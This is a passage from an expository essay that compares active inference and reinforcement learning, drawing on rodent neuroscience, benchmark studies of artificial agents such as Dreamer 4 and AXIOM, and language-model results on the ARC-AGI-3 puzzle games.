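Place cells are neurons in the hippocampus that fire when a rat is in a particular location. During pauses and sleep, they often fire in rapid sequences that trace a path through the maze, which is called replay. In 2006 David Foster and Matthew Wilson reported that after a run, the sequences often went backwards from the place where the rat had stopped to eat. In 2013 Brad Pfeiffer and Foster found that sequences before a run tended to follow the path the rat was about to take to a remembered goal.

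Replay before a choice could reflect planning, but reinforcement learners can also use replay to improve stored values. For the simple Q-learner in Tolman's maze, one backward replay after the first pellet could pass the food's value back to the first junction. The same sequence resembles the backward messages of planning as inference, so we cannot tell from the direction of replay which computation it serves.

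Hippocampal replay does not always show where an animal will go next. Anna Gillespie and colleagues reported in 2021 that replay in their task reflected rats' past experiences rather than their next choice. Solway and Botvinick noted a different difficulty, which was that their model represented the steps of a plan in parallel, whereas hippocampal neurons had represented possible future positions one after another.

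### A map of progress towards goals

*A cellular basis for mapping behavioural structure* (El-Gaby, Harris and colleagues, 2024) studied how mice reuse what they know when the goals move. The mice collected water from four places, A, B, C and D, in a repeating loop. The places changed from task to task, but they always formed a four-step loop. Experienced mice often went straight from D to A on their first trial in a new task, before they had ever made that journey.

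The researchers recorded from the medial frontal cortex and found that 74 per cent of neurons responded to the mouse's progress towards its next goal. One neuron might fire early in every journey and another late, however long the journey was. Some also fired at a fixed point in the loop after a particular step of behaviour, so together they encoded the whole sequence of upcoming steps. The same patterns of activity appeared during sleep.

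An active inference agent has since produced similar patterns. In *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience and frontal cortical coding*, Van de Maele, Verbelen and colleagues (2026) simulated an agent with one model of the maze and another of the abstract loop, connected by a learned mapping that assigned each goal in the loop to a place. Some of the agent's units tracked its progress to the next goal, and others responded to progress and place together.

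The progress signal comes from a penalty the researchers added to expected free energy for being far from the intended goal. Any planner that computes distances would produce a similar signal. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, a goal worth 1 has a value of 0.73 from three moves away and 0.9 from one move away. The pattern that best matches the recordings therefore doesn't depend on expected free energy, the score that distinguishes active inference.

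Another important difference between the agent and the mice is that the agent's upper level has units that stand for goals such as A or B in every task, whereas the mouse neurons did not keep their preferred stage of the loop when the task changed. (Neurons whose goal code carries over between tasks do exist in rhesus monkeys.) El-Gaby and colleagues think that the frontal cortex stores a new sequence directly in its ongoing activity, without linking abstract goals to places. The agent depends on that link. Van de Maele and colleagues describe their comparison with the recordings as qualitative, and suggest testing whether disrupting different groups of neurons impairs different parts of the task.

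### Neurons in a dish

In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues tried to test the free energy principle with neurons that had no body and no natural reward. They grew human or mouse cortical neurons on a chip and connected them to a version of the video game Pong. Electrodes signalled where the ball was, and the neurons' activity moved the paddle. The neurons received a brief, predictable pulse after a hit and four seconds of unpredictable stimulation after a miss. If neurons act to avoid unpredictable input, they should learn to hit the ball.

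The cultures' rallies lengthened modestly within minutes. Cultures did not improve in the same way when silence followed a miss, or when the game continued without feedback. The researchers also ran the game without stimulation and with no cells on the chip. These controls make it unlikely that the paddle's movements just happened to suit the game.

These results don't establish that unpredictability caused the improvement. Stimulation after a miss also lasted about 40 times as long as the pulse after a hit, so it might have acted as an ordinary punishment or disrupted the activity that had led to the miss. A better control would follow each miss with the same amount of stimulation in a fixed pattern that the neurons could learn to predict. If the cultures still improved, unpredictability could not explain the improvement. Much of the public criticism instead concerned the paper's language.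 In 2023, Fuat Balcı and a large group of other neuroscientists objected to its claim that the cultures showed sentience.

A 2025 study by Moein Khajehnejad, Kagan and others compared such cultures with three deep reinforcement learning algorithms. The cultures improved more when the algorithms had only as much experience as a culture gets in a short session. But deep networks start with random connections and normally need many thousands of games, so they are a weak comparison over so short a time. A simple Q-learner would be a fairer comparison, because it would have only 16 values to learn if it distinguished eight positions of the ball relative to the paddle and two movements.

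## Which kind of artificial agent adapts better?

An engineer can build an agent that uses only one proposed mechanism of behaviour, but a neuroscientist can't isolate a mechanism this way in a rat. If an agent that minimises expected free energy learns to find food, that mechanism is enough for the task, and the engineer can measure how much experience and computation the agent needed. This doesn't show that rats work the same way, because another mechanism may also be enough. A comparison of two agents is informative only if they differ in little besides the mechanism being tested, and in most published comparisons they differ in many other ways.

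### Early contests in small worlds

In *Active inference*, one of the first direct comparisons, Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019) tested several agents on a frozen lake of three by three squares. Each agent earned 100 points for reaching a Frisbee and nothing for falling into a hole. The Frisbee was on one of two squares and the hole on the other. When the Frisbee and hole stayed in place for all 500 episodes, the active inference agent averaged 99.9 points, a Bayesian reinforcement learner that used Thompson sampling averaged 99.8, and a Q-learner averaged 97.8.

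The researchers then swapped the Frisbee and the hole five times during the 500 episodes. Active inference still averaged 98.9, but the Q-learner fell to 66.1 and the Bayesian learner to 64.4. The active inference agent's model included a hidden state for which of the two layouts applied, so the agent could detect a swap from a single fall. The Bayesian learner counted how often it had found the reward in each place, and the old counts slowed its adjustment, as they did for the counting agent with the broken dispenser in the first section.

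The advantage came from a hidden state that Sajid and colleagues included in only one agent's model, and they acknowledge that a Bayesian learner with more such design choices might do as well. The two agents already behaved alike when nothing moved, and both kept exploring when the researchers removed all rewards, while the Q-learner went round in circles.

In another simulation, the active inference agent started without preferences and learned them from what it observed. Agents that happened to find the Frisbee first learned to seek it, while those that fell into the hole first came to expect to fall and learned to go straight there. Sajid and colleagues accept this as a coherent way for an agent to persist, but an animal that behaved this way would soon die if the hole could kill it. As the fourth section argued about hungry rats, an agent can't reliably learn what is good for it from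 what usually happens to it.

In *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference*, Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues (2020) tested harder tasks, using neural networks as the agent's model. Their agent minimised the divergence between the futures it predicted and those it preferred, an objective mentioned in the third section as an alternative to expected free energy. In a mountain-car task that gave a reward only at the goal, it learned to reach the goal in a single episode. A version without information gain usually failed to find the goal. In a second task, catching a ball in a cup, information gain made little difference because random movements were often enough to succeed.

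The agent also beat soft actor-critic (SAC), a method that rewards varied actions, at making a simulated animal run and flip. But SAC is model-free, so this result could reflect the benefit of having any model. *Distributional Active Inference* cites several other studies in which active inference did about as well as standard reinforcement learning.

### Ten episodes from scratch

The planners in the June 2026 grid worlds knew the structure of their world in advance. In November, Nuijten and de Vries (2026) removed that advantage in *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models*. Their agent started with random neural networks and no data, and had ten episodes of 300 to 500 steps to learn each of four tasks: swinging a pendulum upright, driving the mountain car to its goal, lifting the tip of a two-jointed arm (the acrobot) above a line, and swinging up a pole attached to a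 moving cart. The reward was the same everywhere except near the goal, so it gave no guidance to an agent that had never been there.

The networks turned each situation and action into a list of features, φ, and the last layer of the model kept a probability distribution over its weights instead of single values. This gave the expected information gain from a transition a simple form:

information gain = (d/2) × ln(1 + φᵀSφ)

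where d is the number of hidden dimensions and S describes how uncertain the weights still are. With one hidden dimension and a single feature that always equals 1, the gain is 0.35 nats before the agent has any data and 0.005 nats after 99 observations. Familiar places therefore soon stop being attractive. At every step, the agent simulated 16 futures of 40 steps each, adjusted its actions to raise preference and information gain together, took the first action and planned again.

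Nuijten and de Vries compared it with four reinforcement learners. PETS learns five networks that predict what will happen, tries out many action sequences in them and starts on the one with the most predicted reward. A second version of PETS received a bonus, tuned separately for each task, for going where its five networks disagreed. MBPO trains a policy on short imagined runs, and SAC learns from real experience only. The table gives the percentage of the tenth episode that each agent spent at the goal, averaged over ten runs.

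| Agent | Pendulum | Mountain car | Acrobot | Cart-pole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active inference | 75 | 38 | 21 | 89 |
| The same, without information terms | 0 | 0 | 0 | 89 |
| PETS | 0 | 0 | 3 | 42 |
| PETS with tuned bonus | 27 | 33 | 13 | 42 |
| MBPO | 23 | 21 | 2 | 30 |
| SAC | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Random actions | 3 | 32 | 3 | 5 |

The second row is the most informative because that agent had the same model and planner as the full agent and differed only in ignoring information. When the goal was more than 40 steps away, every future it could simulate looked equally good, so it had no reason to move. By the tenth episode, it had visited 0.2 per cent of the acrobot's possible states, against 17 per cent for the full agent. On the cart-pole, however, random actions swung the light pole through the upright position in half of all episodes, so the agent found the goal by chance.

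The mountain car result is much weaker than it looks, because the simulation let a car that had passed the hilltop rest at the edge of the track, inside the goal region. Random driving therefore did almost as well as active inference. The full agent spent 66 per cent of its second episode at the goal but did worse in its tenth, because it kept trying to stop on the slope where its preference was highest. The task does show that the agent without information terms stopped exploring. In half of the runs, it reached the goal during the first episode, while its model was still mostly random, but it never reached the goal after the second episode.

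The comparison with PETS is harder to interpret. PETS looked 25 steps ahead instead of 40, and Nuijten and de Vries shrank its networks from 500 units per layer to 64 to match their own. It also searched for actions differently. Any of these could explain part of the gap, and adding a bonus to PETS closed some of it. The choice of measure also mattered. The researchers had planned to count successful runs, but random actions often met their criterion on the acrobot, so they changed the measure after seeing the results. By the original count, active inference succeeded on the acrobot in 20 of 20 runs and PETS with the bonus in 18, which is not a significant difference.

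One practical advantage was that a single scale for the preferences worked for all four tasks, even though that scale acts as an exploration weight. Making the preferences up to ten times stronger did no harm in the three tasks where the researchers tried it. By contrast, the bonuses that suited PETS best on the pendulum and the mountain car made it fail on the cart-pole every time. Nuijten and de Vries expect the right scale to change on larger problems, because information gain grows with the number of things an agent observes and preference doesn't.

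The tasks had at most six numbers per observation, and the agent, like PETS and MBPO, received the formula for its reward instead of having to learn it. When the reward guided the agent towards the goal from a distance, the version without information terms succeeded in every run on both tasks tested, so seeking information brought no benefit. The experiment is good evidence that an agent needs directed exploration when rewards are rare. It doesn't show that the agent needs expected free energy in particular, because in this model minimising it amounts to maximising reward plus information gain, which a reinforcement learner could also do.

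### What reinforcement learning does at scale

Reinforcement learners have mastered far larger tasks than agents that plan by inference, usually with far more experience. In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues used Q-learning to train a neural network on 49 Atari games, giving it only the screen and the score. After about 38 days of play per game, it reached at least three-quarters of a professional tester's score in more than half of the games. In 2019 OpenAI Five, another model-free learner, beat the world champions at the strategy game Dota 2 after the equivalent of about 45,000 years of play. No animal lives long enough to get that much experience, but a computer can play thousands of games at once.

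An agent that learns a model of its environment can learn more from the same amount of real experience. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) explains that an agent with an accurate model can improve its policy entirely on imagined play, and needs the real game only to improve the model. The Dreamer agents are the best-known examples. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap taught the fourth Dreamer agent to play Minecraft without letting it interact with the game during training.

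Dreamer 4 first learned to predict video from about 2,500 hours of recorded human gameplay. It then learned to imitate the players' mouse and keyboard actions and to predict the reward for each of 20 tasks. Finally, it practised inside its own predictions, using reinforcement learning to raise the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. A penalty kept the policy close to the imitation it had started from, much like the penalty used to train language models.

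The researchers tested the agent in 1,000 new worlds, for an hour of game time each, and prompted it with a fixed series of tasks leading to a diamond. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90 per cent of games and an iron one in 29 per cent, but found a diamond in only 0.7 per cent. Experienced human players take about 20 minutes, or about 24,000 actions, to find one. A rival agent, a large vision and language model adapted to imitate the players, made an iron pickaxe in 11 per cent of games. Practice in imagination improved on imitation most for the hardest items to get.

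The model learned a good deal from video alone. When Hafner and colleagues supplied the players' actions for only 100 of the 2,500 hours, it still predicted the effects of actions almost as well as when it had all of them. It could also predict the effects of actions in two regions of the game for which its training data included video but no actions. A supporter of planning as inference could fairly claim this part of Dreamer as an example of that approach, since it is a generative model that learns by prediction, but Dreamer's policy learns to maximise reward.

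Dreamer 4 is good at different things from Nuijten and de Vries's November agent. Dreamer 4 didn't have to explore, because human players had already found the diamonds. Once trained, it chooses actions from a learned policy without simulating the future first, so it would presumably need more training if the rules of the game changed. The November agent seeks out its own data and makes a new plan at every step, but it has never had to interpret images. It also needs far less hardware than Dreamer 4, which was trained on between 256 and 1,024 specialised chips.

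### An agent that starts with objects

*AXIOM* (2025), from the company Verses, describes an active inference agent that plays games from the screen. The agent's model groups pixels into objects, sorts the objects into types, and explains their movement with a small set of patterns such as falling and bouncing. Another part of the model uses what is near an object to predict how it will move and whether the agent will score points. If nothing in the model explains a new event, the agent adds a component, and every 500 frames it tries to merge components that do the same job. This way, the agent can learn a general rule about balls that reach the bottom of the screen from missing one ball.

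The researchers wrote ten simple games and gave each agent 10,000 steps per game. They compared AXIOM with BBF, a model-free learner designed to learn from little data, and with DreamerV3, the version before Dreamer 4. The table shows the total reward in five of the games.

| Game | AXIOM | AXIOM without information gain | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt | 206 | 216 | 4 | 6 |
| Gold | 190 | 207 | −26 | −21 |
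| Bounce | 27 | 8 | −1 | 14 |
| Drive | −49 | −32 | −37 | −45 |
| Cross | −68 | −7 | −48 | −27 |

AXIOM beat both rivals in six of the ten games, sometimes by a wide margin, and had at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with 420 million for DreamerV3. The researchers report that it did at least as well as both rivals in every game, but in their own results it scored lower than both rivals in Drive and Cross.

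Information gain did not produce this success. The agent's average reward was higher without it in eight of the ten games, although many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. The version that planned only for reward beat both rivals in nine games. The researchers explain that seeking information drew the agent to informative places where it lost points. Unlike the tasks in the November study, their games gave frequent feedback, so an agent could learn from its score without seeking information.

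The object-based model probably accounts for most of AXIOM's advantage. A person who starts a new video game already knows that it will contain things that move and collide. AXIOM started with the same knowledge, whereas BBF and DreamerV3 had to learn it from pixels. Both did improve when given more than 10,000 steps. The researchers acknowledge that they engineered this knowledge by hand, and they leave Atari and Minecraft to future work. A reinforcement learner could use the same model, and the version of AXIOM without information gain is nearly such a learner.

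The computation required for planning is another obstacle to larger games. As of October 2026, *JAXbounce* (2026), a benchmark based on a Pong-like game, still left amortised inference and better plan sampling to future work.

### Games without instructions

Large language models now combine methods from both sides. Developers first train a network to predict text, then train it with rewards, and the finished system can reason at length before it acts. *Reinforcement Learning* likens this approach to Dreamer 4's, except that in a language model the policy and the world model are the same network.

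ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, tests whether such systems can adapt to something new. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured squares and a list of permitted actions, but is not told the rules or the goal. The score depends on how many actions the system takes compared with people playing for the first time, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). To score 100 per cent, the system must complete every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. The people in that baseline had one attempt at each game and the same information as the machines, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

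The best model scored about 0.5 per cent in March and 7.8 per cent in July. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on the software around it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The second set-up, called a provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100 per cent with the adapter, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. ARC Prize reports the two set-ups separately because the standard one compares models on equal terms, while the adapter shows how well a model does with its own developer's tools for managing memory.

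Partial observation explains the gap between the two set-ups. A player who cannot see the rules has to remember which possibilities the evidence has ruled out, and short notes lose some of that information. OpenAI had found the same with an earlier model, as it reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

GPT-6 Astra's notes contained a compact model of each game, with the positions of objects, the effect of each control and the order of the next moves. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. When ARC Prize also let it run code, it wrote a route-finder for a maze game, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened.

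Zeng and colleagues' software, Schema, requires a language model to work this way. The language model writes the rules of each game as a program, tests the program against everything it has seen, and uses it to plan. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 95.4 per cent, though the higher score uses the better of two attempts at games where the first went badly. The network's weights were the same in both cases, so it adapted by building a model of the game during play, not by further training. This is strong evidence that models help with unfamiliar problems, but model-based reinforcement learning and active inference both predict that.

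It is harder to say whether the systems resemble planning as inference or reinforcement learning. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes one that scored 75.6 per cent on the competition's public leaderboard with an open language model on a single graphics card. It tests a guess about the rules with a few actions, then records it as confirmed or ruled out. This looks like information seeking, but the agent has no learned exploration policy and no explicit score for what it learns. One submission switched to weights trained by reinforcement learning after six hours. Frieder attributes the result to many design choices together rather than to any single one.

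Less is known about the commercial systems. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs symbolic models of the world, welcomed Astra's notes but complained that outsiders know little about how the system works. The notes are readable, but they do not show how the network chose its experiments.

The games also leave out most of what would separate the two explanations. Their outcomes are certain, and the second section showed that several types of inference then choose the same actions. The player has no body to keep alive. A player must learn the rules to finish, so exploring is always useful and a pure reward maximiser would explore too. The test of useless information from the sixth section would separate the explanations better. In a game, it could be a door that takes one action to open and hides something new that can't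 affect the score.
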